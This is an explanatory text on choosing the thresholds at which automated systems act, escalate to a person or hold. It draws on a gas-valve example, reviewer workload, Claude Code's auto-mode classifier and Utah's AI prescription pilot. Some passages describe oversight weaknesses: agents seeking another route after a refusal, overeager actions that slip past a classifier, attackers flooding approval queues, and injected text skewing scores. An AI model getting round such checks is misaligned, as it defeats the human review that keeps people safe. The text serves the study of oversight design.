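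The person's answer also needs a clear scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of how software practitioners handle permissions, reports that agents usually look for another route after a refusal. That helps if the person objected to the method but not if they objected to the aim, so the request should offer "not this way" and "not at all" as separate answers. If the person changes the action, the governor should check the hard conditions again, as Besanson (2026) requires in *SARC*. For example, an operator who replies "close valve 5 instead" may not know that someone is working on that valve.

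### How many requests reviewers can answer

Suppose a company runs the leak system at many sites and receives 2,000 suspected leaks a day. If 15% fall in the warning band and each takes four minutes to review, review takes 2,000 × 0.15 × 4 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, a day.

One desk staffed around the clock seems to have four hours to spare. But requests arrive irregularly, and a reviewer can't save up the quiet periods for the busy ones. Besanson estimates the delay with a standard queueing formula. If λ requests arrive per hour, and each of c reviewers can complete μ per hour, the average wait before a review starts is

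W = P(all reviewers are busy) / (cμ − λ).

With one reviewer, the probability that a request has to wait is λ/μ. If λ is 12.5 requests per hour and μ is 15, that probability is 0.833, and the average wait is 0.833/(15 − 12.5) hours, or 20 minutes.

| Share in the warning band | Review work per day | Average wait, one reviewer on duty | Average wait, two on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3 hours | 5 minutes | 20 seconds |
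| 15% | 20 hours | 20 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 17% | 22.7 hours | 68 minutes | 69 seconds |
| 20% | 26.7 hours | Grows without limit | 107 seconds |

Raising the band's share of cases from 15% to 17% more than triples the wait for a single reviewer. At 18%, the work fills all 24 hours, and the queue has no stable length. A small change to a threshold could cause an increase this large if many cases score close to it.

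The wait also depends on the mix of easy and hard reviews. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula for a single queue, in which the wait rises with the variability of the review times. If every review took exactly four minutes, the 20-minute wait would fall to 10. If nine reviews in ten took two minutes and the tenth took 22, the average review would still take four minutes, but the wait would be 32.5 minutes.

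Review capacity that covers the average load can still be too small in many periods. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) measured the share of events that needed review in several fraud datasets. Two of them had similar averages, 43.1% and 46.0%, but enough capacity to review 50% of events would have been too small in 10.8% of periods for the first and 40.8% for the second.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes using operating records to set the limit on a reviewer's workload. The organisation plots daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, and keeps the workload below the point where errors start to rise. For the leak system, that point could be well below 20 hours of work a day at a 24-hour desk.

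If the warning band has to shrink, the cost table can help to decide where to cut it. The company can raise the cost assigned to a warning until the number of requests fits the reviewers' time. At the original cost of 5 units, the system warns for leak probabilities between 0.00625 and 0.317. At 40 units, it warns only between 0.05 and 0.20, so it logs more low-probability leaks without alerting a reviewer and closes more valves without asking. The company can also use the new cost as the value of a reviewer's time. If hiring another reviewer costs less than 40 units per warning, the company should do that instead of moving the thresholds.

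The company should choose its thresholds for busy periods in advance, because otherwise each reviewer will in effect choose their own. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who is trying to keep the whole workflow moving checks only the riskier outputs when the queue is long, and spends less time on those. Each decision is rational, but scrutiny falls when the load is highest.

### When nobody answers

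*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends three responses when requests exceed the reviewers' capacity: slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A gas leak continues while a request waits for approval, so a plant also needs a default for requests that nobody answers in time.

In Besanson's worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, then the system refuses it. Besanson tests such arrangements by comparing the average wait with the time available, which is too lenient. With two reviewers on duty, the leak system's average wait is 50 seconds, yet under the same queueing model about 12% of requests, or 37 a day, would take more than ten minutes to answer, including the review. With one reviewer, 66% would, so the system would apply its default in most cases.

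| Default | Request to close the valve | Request to reopen the valve | Purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | The valve closes | Gas may flow into a leak | The company buys something nobody approved |
| Hold | Gas may keep escaping | The valve stays closed | The company buys nothing |
| Move to a safe state | The valve closes | The valve stays closed | The company buys nothing |

Executing by default is a dangerous general rule because it removes the need for approval whenever reviewers are busy. An attacker could cause this by flooding the queue. Defaulting to a safe state is the only rule that suits all three requests, provided that engineers have established which state is safe for each action.

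For valve closures, the best default can depend on the score. Once the deadline has passed, asking is no longer an option, so the threshold for closing drops to 0.091, the value calculated earlier for a plant without warnings. If a warning with a score of 0.20 goes unanswered, the system should therefore close the valve, provided the hard conditions hold. If the score is 0.05, it should leave the valve open and alert a second person.

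The system doesn't always have to wait for the deadline. In Zabolotnii's design, the system checks the reviewer's workload and queue at the time of the request, and treats review as unavailable if an answer could not arrive in time. The governor can then apply its default immediately, which may save several minutes during a gas leak.

### What clinicians want from an escalation

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI that prescribes drugs without a clinician reviewing each decision, as a pilot in Utah does for some renewals. When asked how much a calibrated escalation mechanism would affect their willingness to permit this, 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without one.

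Support for AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off was 5% or less for all new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. It was highest, at 23.5%, for low-risk refills for patients without complex conditions.

The clinicians also rated two agents against one that never escalates, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe. The agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06. These ratings are weak evidence about calibration because the questionnaire defined calibrated escalation as halting and referring a case when confidence falls below a set threshold, without explaining what calibration adds. Some respondents may have rated the uncalibrated agent lower just because they disliked the word "uncalibrated".

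The results on what to show a reviewer are more useful to a designer. In one scenario the AI was unsure because several drugs were defensible, and in the other because it had seen few similar patients in training.

| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs | Few similar patients in training |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

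LaRocco and colleagues argue for withholding any recommendation in the second case. The model has no sound basis for one, and clinicians may follow it anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. But fewer than half the clinicians preferred having no recommendation, and some wanted both displays. A reasonable compromise is to show the data first and the model's options only after the reviewer has recorded a view. At the plant, the operator would see the gas readings before the model's diagnosis.

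Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect some bias towards negative answers. The survey also measured opinions about imagined cases, so it cannot establish that either display leads to better prescribing.

### Who chooses the thresholds and who takes the blame

The survey asked who should set the escalation threshold, and no single option won a majority. A combined 59.5% of respondents chose regulators, independent clinical boards or multi-stakeholder bodies, while only 5.3% chose AI companies.

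The clinicians then rated, from 0 to 5, how responsible each of five parties was in four scenarios where a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed. In two scenarios the AI acted without telling anyone how confident it was. In the other two it stated its confidence and escalated, and the clinician agreed with it.

On average, respondents held organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than individuals in all four scenarios. The gap was smallest when the AI had said it was unsure and the clinician had agreed. When the AI had acted alone, respondents blamed the company 0.29 points more if it had been confident than if it had been unsure.

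The comparison probably understates how much respondents blamed the clinician, because the average for individuals also includes the patient, whom they blamed least in every scenario. LaRocco and colleagues also conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they know the AI's confidence. But the scenarios that stated the AI's confidence were also the ones in which the clinician approved the prescription, and that alone could explain the difference.

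Widening the warning band makes a system look better supervised, but it also makes reviewers answerable for more decisions. If they have no time to examine the cases, they are held responsible for decisions they do not control. Several clinicians wrote that they would not use AI at all under those conditions.

The person accountable for the harm should therefore set the error costs or the error budget, and the manager who employs the reviewers should confirm that they can handle the resulting load. An engineer can then calculate the thresholds. The vendor should supply evidence about the score but should not make the final choice, because it has an interest in high coverage. Reviewers also need a say, since they know how long a proper check takes. Besanson would give every threshold a named owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes, so that an investigator can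 find out who accepted the risk.

### What routine approval achieves

Users pay less attention to approval requests when they are frequent. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with a few cases involving both.

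Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they pay more attention when asked about the overall approach.

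In a controlled study, an outside research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure. Even the fresher testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts of the same kind would not have made them good reviewers. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. An operator who knows the plant might do much better, but nobody should assume the 80% in the cost table without measuring it.

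*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also found that reducing the number of prompts was not enough to improve protection. In a simulated day, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model first filtered out eight harmless actions, leaving 10 prompts, people blocked 53.9% of the seven.

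A third group wrote their own rules in advance, and 81% of the rules they chose were "ask me". They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged everything. Yan added later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised, and the session was too short to test fatigue over a working day. Still, the result does not support the idea that people will decide well merely because a system interrupts them less.

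### How Claude Code decides without asking

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most prompts with a model that judges each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, describes the order of the checks:

1. Reading and searching files, and other actions on a fixed safe list, go ahead without a check.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
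3. Everything else goes to a classifier, whose first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it at length and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

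The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic tested each stage on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
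| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. There were only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

Adding the second stage sets a threshold implicitly, even though it doesn't specify a number. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage avoids about 780 unnecessary blocks for each additional overeager action it lets through. It is worth having if letting through one such action is less than about 780 times as bad as an unnecessary block, which may be true of an ordinary coding project but not of a gas plant.

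In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic both sells the product and published the results. The testers' decisions reflect how people typically approve commands, not how they review them carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves.

### Fewer requests and the errors they miss

Asking for approval less often leaves reviewers more attention for dangerous requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. In a test on 125 actions by coding agents, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%.

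Turan makes clear that the result follows from the assumed decline, so it shows that more review can be worse, but not how often it is. In practice, the gain also depends on the reviewer being good to begin with, and Anthropic's testers were not. Improving the requests matters as much as reducing their number. A plant could combine 40 alarms from one suspected leak into a single request that states what closing the valve would do and includes the readings.

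The main objection is that a governor that requests approval only in doubtful cases will act on its confident mistakes without review. In the ten past cases at the plant, the false alarm that scored 0.92 would close the valve before an operator could review it. Requesting approval in every case would at least give someone a chance to notice the mistake.

In Anthropic's study, testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier let through. Adding manual approval of every action would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The case for human review is stronger where reviewers have evidence that the model lacks. For example, an operator who can see a maintenance crew venting gas may catch a confident error that no classifier could.

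Reviewing a random sample of high-confidence actions partly addresses the risk that the system is confidently wrong. If a company's system closes 100 valves a day without approval, a technician could investigate ten of them at random, after they have closed so that the review doesn't delay protection. If the technician finds no wrong closures in a month of 300 independent reviews, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of these closures are wrong. The technician should establish whether there was a leak before seeing the confidence score, since a high score could influence the finding.

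Reviewing a 10% sample of automatic closures would still miss most wrong ones on the day, so it measures confident errors more than it prevents them. It also works poorly for very rare errors. If one automatic closure in 10,000 goes badly wrong and there are 100 a day, such an error would happen about every 100 days, and the sample would include one about every 1,000 days.

Reviewers miss errors too, and the company can estimate how many by planting cases with known errors, as both *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* and *Flow-by-Flow* recommend. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and report that 1% of real closures were wrong, the true figure is probably nearer 1.7%. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers did, it could be above 7%. This correction is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

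## Testing thresholds before the system acts alone

A calculated threshold is a prediction about how the governor will behave in a working plant. Plant staff can test this prediction in five stages, ordered from harmless to risky, so that most faults appear before the system controls a valve.

### Five stages

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
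| Replay | The governor decides on past incidents with known outcomes | Coverage and error rates at any threshold | Live delays, operators' responses, and kinds of leak missing from the archive |
| Injected faults | Engineers feed it wrong or missing inputs | Whether hard conditions and defaults work | How often such faults occur, and faults nobody thought of |
| Shadow operation | It decides on live readings, but nothing moves | The current mix of cases, and problems with live data | The effects of its own actions |
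| Execution with approval | An operator approves each closure | Whether valve and operator respond in time | How it performs with nobody checking |
| Limited autonomous execution | It closes valves alone at one site, up to a daily cap | Actual consequences | Rare failures, and conditions at other sites |

The plant's existing alarms and trips stay in service throughout testing, because a system in a shadow test would not stop a real leak. If engineers change the model or a threshold at any stage, testing starts again from replay, because the earlier results came from a different system.

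The owner should set the pass mark for each stage before it begins. The software company GitLab similarly advises choosing a success rate and a number of instances before widening an agent's autonomy. Once an agent passes, GitLab would reverse the burden of proof and ask at each review why its autonomy has not widened. That may suit code review, where a team can usually undo a bad change. But whoever wants less supervision over reopening a gas valve should still have to justify it.

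### What to measure

Each action class needs its own results. Suppose the company replays 1,000 independent incidents, 265 of them real leaks, using the thresholds from the cost table: 0.00625 for a warning and 0.317 for closing the valve. The invented results for closing are:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 290 closures in 1,000 incidents (29%) |
| Executed error rate | 66 of 290 closures wrong (23%, 95% interval 18% to 28%) |
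| Missed actions | 41 leaks on which the governor only warned |
| Needless warnings | 469 of 510 warnings |
| Response time | Unknown until the live stages |
| Harm-weighted loss | 17,350 units |

The governor's total loss is 17,350 units, made up of 6,600 from false closures, 2,550 from the attention that warnings demand, and an expected 8,200 from the 41 leaks left to the operator. Warning the operator about every incident would have produced a loss of 58,000, so the governor is far better than no automation on these cases. But the replay includes no operator and assumes that operators catch 80% of the leaks they are warned about. If they caught 40%, the governor's loss would be 33,750.

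Testers should measure response time from the gas reading to the moment the valve is shut, and report the slowest cases as well as the average.

### Threshold sweeps

In a threshold sweep, an engineer varies one setting around its chosen value and repeats the replay. Here is a sweep of the closing threshold on the same 1,000 incidents:

| Closing threshold | Coverage | Wrong closures | Leaks left to the operator | Change in loss |
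|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 38% | 133 of 380 (35%) | 18 | +1,650 |
| 0.25 | 34% | 102 of 340 (30%) | 27 | +550 |
| 0.317 | 29% | 66 of 290 (23%) | 41 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 26% | 47 of 260 (18%) | 52 | +450 |
| 0.50 | 24% | 36 of 240 (15%) | 61 | +1,250 |

The loss changes by less than 10% across the whole range. A correct cost-based threshold should produce this result, because warning and closing have the same expected cost at the threshold and nearly the same close to it. A steep change near the threshold therefore suggests that the scores there are wrong. In this replay, 14 of the 50 incidents between 0.25 and 0.317 were leaks. If 30 had been leaks, lowering the threshold to 0.25 would have cut the loss by 4,250, and the engineer would have had reason to suspect that the score understates the danger in that range.

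A small change in the threshold can change coverage sharply without changing the number of errors. In the earlier example with 2,000 proposals, loosening the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the number of closures from 700 to 1,100 and added no wrong ones. But because 400 proposals scored between 0.80 and 0.85, a model update that shifted scores by a few hundredths could add or remove hundreds of closures even if the threshold stayed the same.

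The sweep should also cover the warning threshold, the deadline for an answer and the maximum age of a sensor reading. It has to vary some settings together, because a lower warning threshold may overload a single reviewer but do little harm when two are on duty. An engineer who uses the sweep to pick a better value needs to test it on fresh cases, since the best result in a sweep is partly due to luck.

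### Boundary cases and injected faults

Most faults in a governor's logic lie at the edges of its rules, and ordinary cases seldom reach them. Engineers can write down the required result for each edge in advance:

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Score of 0.3168, which the screen rounds to 0.317 | Warning, valve stays open |
| Score of exactly 0.317, hard conditions met | Valve closes |
| Score of 0.99, detector has failed its self-test | Proposal goes to the operator |
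| No score, because the scoring program has crashed | Warning |
| One detector reads 40% of the explosive limit and its neighbour reads 0 | Warning that shows both readings |
| Warning at 0.20, no answer in two minutes, hard conditions met | Valve closes |
| Warning at 0.05, no answer in two minutes | Valve stays open, second person alerted |
| Operator refuses closure one second before the deadline | Valve stays open |

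These tests need no statistics because one wrong result proves a fault. Engineers should also combine them, for example by crashing the scoring program while no reviewer is on duty. Someone outside the design team should write some of the cases, since Zabolotnii's checks missed many more faults when another company's model wrote the test set.

### What shadow operation misses

Shadow operation is a good way to check whether the archive is representative. In the replay, 29% of incidents scored high enough to close the valve. If only 5% do so on live readings, the archive probably contains a higher proportion of real leaks than the sites normally see. Scores calibrated on it would then be too high, and more than 23% of live closures would be wrong.

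When the governor's decisions are logged but not carried out, the log is a poor guide to anything that depends on the valve moving. Suppose a gas leak starts at 10:00 and the governor decides at 10:01 to close the valve. The valve stays open, so the gas level keeps rising and the governor repeats its decision every minute until an operator acts at 10:40. The log shows 40 correct decisions, but a live system would have closed the valve once.

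The log also does not show what would have happened if the system had closed the valve. Closing one valve may change the pressure in a neighbouring line, and the model may misclassify the change as another leak and close a second valve. Engineers can look for such chains in a simulator, but only live closures can confirm that the simulator is right. Once operators know that the system closes valves, they may also watch the detectors less closely than they did during the shadow test.

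### Outcomes that nobody knows

When the governor only logs a suspicion, usually nobody checks it, so a small leak that disperses leaves the same record as a false alarm. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the system's own decisions determine which outcomes people learn. Counting every uninspected case as a correct decision makes the governor look safer the more often it only logs. The approval stage has the same gap, because when the operator refuses a closure, people may never learn whether it was needed.

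Random audits can be used to estimate how many of the cases the system only logs are real leaks. Suppose the company logs 1,600 suspected leaks a day without alerting anyone, and technicians inspect a random 20 of them before the gas can disperse. In 30 days they inspect 600 and find three leaks. Each inspected case represents 80 logged ones, so the estimate is 240 leaks among 48,000 cases, or 0.5%. Because the technicians found only three, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 700. At 700, the leak rate would be about 1.5%, well above the 0.625% at which the system ought to warn someone, so the company needs more inspections before it can trust the lower threshold.

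Inspecting a pipe is safe because it does not change what the system does. The company could also close valves in a few randomly chosen low-scoring cases to study the side effects, if it accepts the lost production. It should never randomly leave valves open in high-scoring cases, or randomly reopen valves, to find out what happens.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing AI prescription renewals with a staged release. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule so that a company can try an AI product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with the telehealth company Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For 12 months, Doctronic's system may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, from a list that began with 192 drugs. It may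 not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and a database of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It must refer the case to a physician if the database holds a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. The agreement also requires referral when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity, but gives no values for them. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

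| Phase | Physician review | Original extent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% | Everyone after that |

In Phase 1, the system acts only with approval. In Phase 2, it acts alone and a full audit follows. The audit can find a wrong renewal, but may not find it before the patient takes the drug.

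The original limit of 250 patients gave weak evidence for a list this long, at little more than one patient per drug. Five drugs on the list reduce clotting. If patients had requested every drug equally often, only six or seven of the 250 would have been taking one of those five, yet the whole list could have moved to phase 2 together. The office has since corrected this. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

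In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Had the system acted alone on its recommendations, coverage, as defined for the gas valve, would have been 72%, and in about 6.5% of all cases the system would have renewed a prescription when the physician wanted more information first.

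A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommendations. This second review could raise the 91% agreement rate but not lower it, because nobody re-examined the cases on which the first physician had agreed. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the sample were 100 cases, 91 agreements would be consistent with a true rate between 84% and 95%.

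Agreement has a deeper problem as a measure, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered and could not see what it had missed. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a dispensing record may lack recent laboratory results, new diagnoses or a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. The physician and the AI can therefore agree on a renewal that the full medical record would rule out. The memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it, partly because many of the people the pilot is meant to help have no regular doctor.

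Doctronic's agreement includes how often physicians and the AI agree among its measures but sets no pass mark, whereas later pilots do. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments, needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that require a physician, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). If all three pilots counted agreement the same way, Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both agreement thresholds, while its 97% would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. A pass mark therefore has to specify whose judgement counts and what happens when reviewers disagree.

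Nolla's threshold of zero missed hard stops is less strict than it looks because its first phase covers only 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). If ten of those patients should trigger a hard stop and the system catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Injecting test cases, such as invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop, would test the rule much faster.

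Some of Doctronic's hard conditions came after launch. In the May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the drug list and asking patients who take any of three blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal. Any warning sign would send the case to a physician. In the same memorandum, the office credited the original list with excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet proposed requiring recent laboratory results for the three blood thinners and a diuretic. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a drug used in headache medicines.

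Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That reason applies only to phase 1. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that review in such pilots becomes episodic as they advance (*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, 2026). In phase 3, the monthly sample would miss at least nine in ten wrong renewals, so the safety of that phase depends on what the earlier phases established.

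The pilot has at least not advanced by default. In October 2026, a year after the agreement was signed, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* that a physician still had to approve every prescription renewal. The agreement's first term was due to end that month, and the office had to make a new decision for it to continue. An earlier status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but no robust evidence of benefit.

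Changing the system could still undermine the results. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was too cautious. The tested version referred those additional cases to a physician, so the 91% figure does not cover them.

### The threshold record

Published accounts of Utah's limits conflict. Becker's Hospital Review, in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, reported in January 2026 that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, when the signed agreement required 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare describes phase 2 as a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires a review of every renewal. An assessor should therefore ask for a signed record of each threshold. For closing the gas valve, it might read:

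| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Calibrated probability that gas is escaping from the line, unrounded, from a named model version |
| Value | Close at 0.317 or above, if the detector has passed its self-test and nobody is working on the valve |
| Source | Cost table: missed leak 1,000, false closure 100, warning 5; operators assumed to catch 80% of leaks after a warning |
| Data | 1,000 independent incidents with known outcomes, none used in training, listed by site and date |
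| Owner | The plant manager, by name, who accepted the costs on 1 October 2026 |
| Test result | Replay: 66 of 290 closures wrong (18% to 28%). Sweep from 0.20 to 0.50: loss rose by less than 10%. All fault tests passed. Four weeks of shadow operation: 27% of incidents reached the threshold, against 29% in replay. Approval stage not yet run |
| Expiry date | 30 September 2027, or immediately if the model, the detectors or the costs change |

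The 80% is the weak entry because nobody has measured what share of leaks operators catch after a warning. This record justifies moving to execution with approval, where the company can measure this. If the figure is below 80%, the company has to recalculate the closing threshold and test the new value in replay again.

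## When thresholds are wrong: cases, signs and correction

A threshold can pass every test and still be wrong in use. If the governor closes the gas valve too readily, production stops and someone complains within the hour, whereas gas from a missed leak can escape for days before a technician finds it. Complaints therefore tend to push the closing threshold up, so the company has to actively look for missed leaks.

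### Six causes and their signs

| Cause | Sign in the plant's records | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold too low | Few incidents that score just above it are real leaks | The calibration, or the costs behind the threshold |
| Threshold too high | Many incidents that score just below it are real leaks | The same |
| Changed population | The share of incidents in each tier moves, or alarms with the same score are right less often | The calibration |
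| Delay that outlasts the hazard | The valve closes correctly, but after the gas has passed the safe limit | The delay, or what the system does during it |
| Tiers that share a faulty signal | The fixed gas trip closes the valve before the governor has even warned anyone | The source of one tier's evidence |
| Flicker | One incident enters and leaves a tier several times within minutes | The threshold for leaving the tier |

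A simple test for the first two causes is to check what share of the incidents scoring close to the plant's closing threshold are real leaks. The threshold is a leak probability of 0.317, so the share should be about 32%. Suppose it is only 10% just above the threshold. Closing the valve for one of those incidents then has an expected cost of 90, compared with 25 for a warning, so the threshold is too low for the scores the model now produces.

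The test cannot reveal a mistake in the assumed costs, so the company should also compare them with what recent false closures and missed leaks cost.

Several tiers give much less protection when they share a signal, because they can fail together. Suppose the warning and the automatic closure each miss 10% of leaks. If they fail independently, both miss the same leak 1% of the time. But if both use a score from one detector, and that detector is frozen 3% of the time, both miss at least 3% of leaks, and a third tier using the same score would miss those leaks too. Text that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, can also distort the agent's score, which affects every tier that uses it.

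### When leaks become rarer

A changed population can ruin a threshold even when the detector works exactly as before. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it raises an alarm for 95% of leaks, and a specificity of 99%, so it stays silent for 99% of harmless events. The table shows what happens in 100,000 events if leaks become ten times rarer:

| | 1% of events are leaks | 0.1% of events are leaks |
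|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Leaks that trigger an alarm | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 990 | 999 |
| All alarms | 1,940 | 1,094 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 49% | 9% |

The number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all events are harmless in both cases. The total number of alarms falls by 44%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

The same alarm now belongs in a different tier, given the plant's costs. Closing the valve is the cheapest option at a leak probability of 49%, but at 9% it has an expected cost of 91, compared with 22 for a warning. A governor that keeps closing the valve at every alarm would incur about four times the necessary cost.

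If only the frequency of leaks has changed, the company can correct the scores without new training. With π₀ as the old share of leaks and π₁ as the new one,

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

When leaks fall from 1% to 0.1% of events, the formula multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 0.099, so a score of 0.86 becomes 0.38 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.28. The governor should still close the valve for the first score but only warn for the second. Correcting the scores this way leaves both thresholds unchanged. The company could instead leave the scores alone, but it would then have to raise the closing threshold from 0.317 to 0.82 and work out a new warning threshold.

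The formula assumes that leaks and harmless events still produce the same readings as before. If a new compressor adds vibration that looks like a leak, harmless events no longer produce the same readings, and the company needs new labelled cases. Leaks can also become more common. If corrosion raises them from 0.1% to 1% of events, a governor calibrated for the lower rate would only issue a warning for alarms that now justify closing the valve. Both problems can appear when a company installs a governor from one site at another.

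### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals installed a model, supplied with their Epic electronic records, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's predictions with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The records ran from December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021), so the results describe the model as it was then.

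The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Wong and colleagues call this substantially worse than the performance its developer reported. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

Moving the threshold could not have solved both problems. By a rough estimate, a hospital with this model could choose only between missing most sepsis cases and alerting staff about most patients. The estimate assumes that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, though the real scores may have a different shape. With an AUROC of 0.63, a threshold that catches a third of sepsis cases also raises an alarm for about 18% of the other patients, and about one alarm in eight is right. A threshold that catches 80%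 of cases raises an alarm for about 65% of the other patients, and only one alarm in 12 is right.

Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Epic and the researchers could therefore both calculate correctly and get different results.

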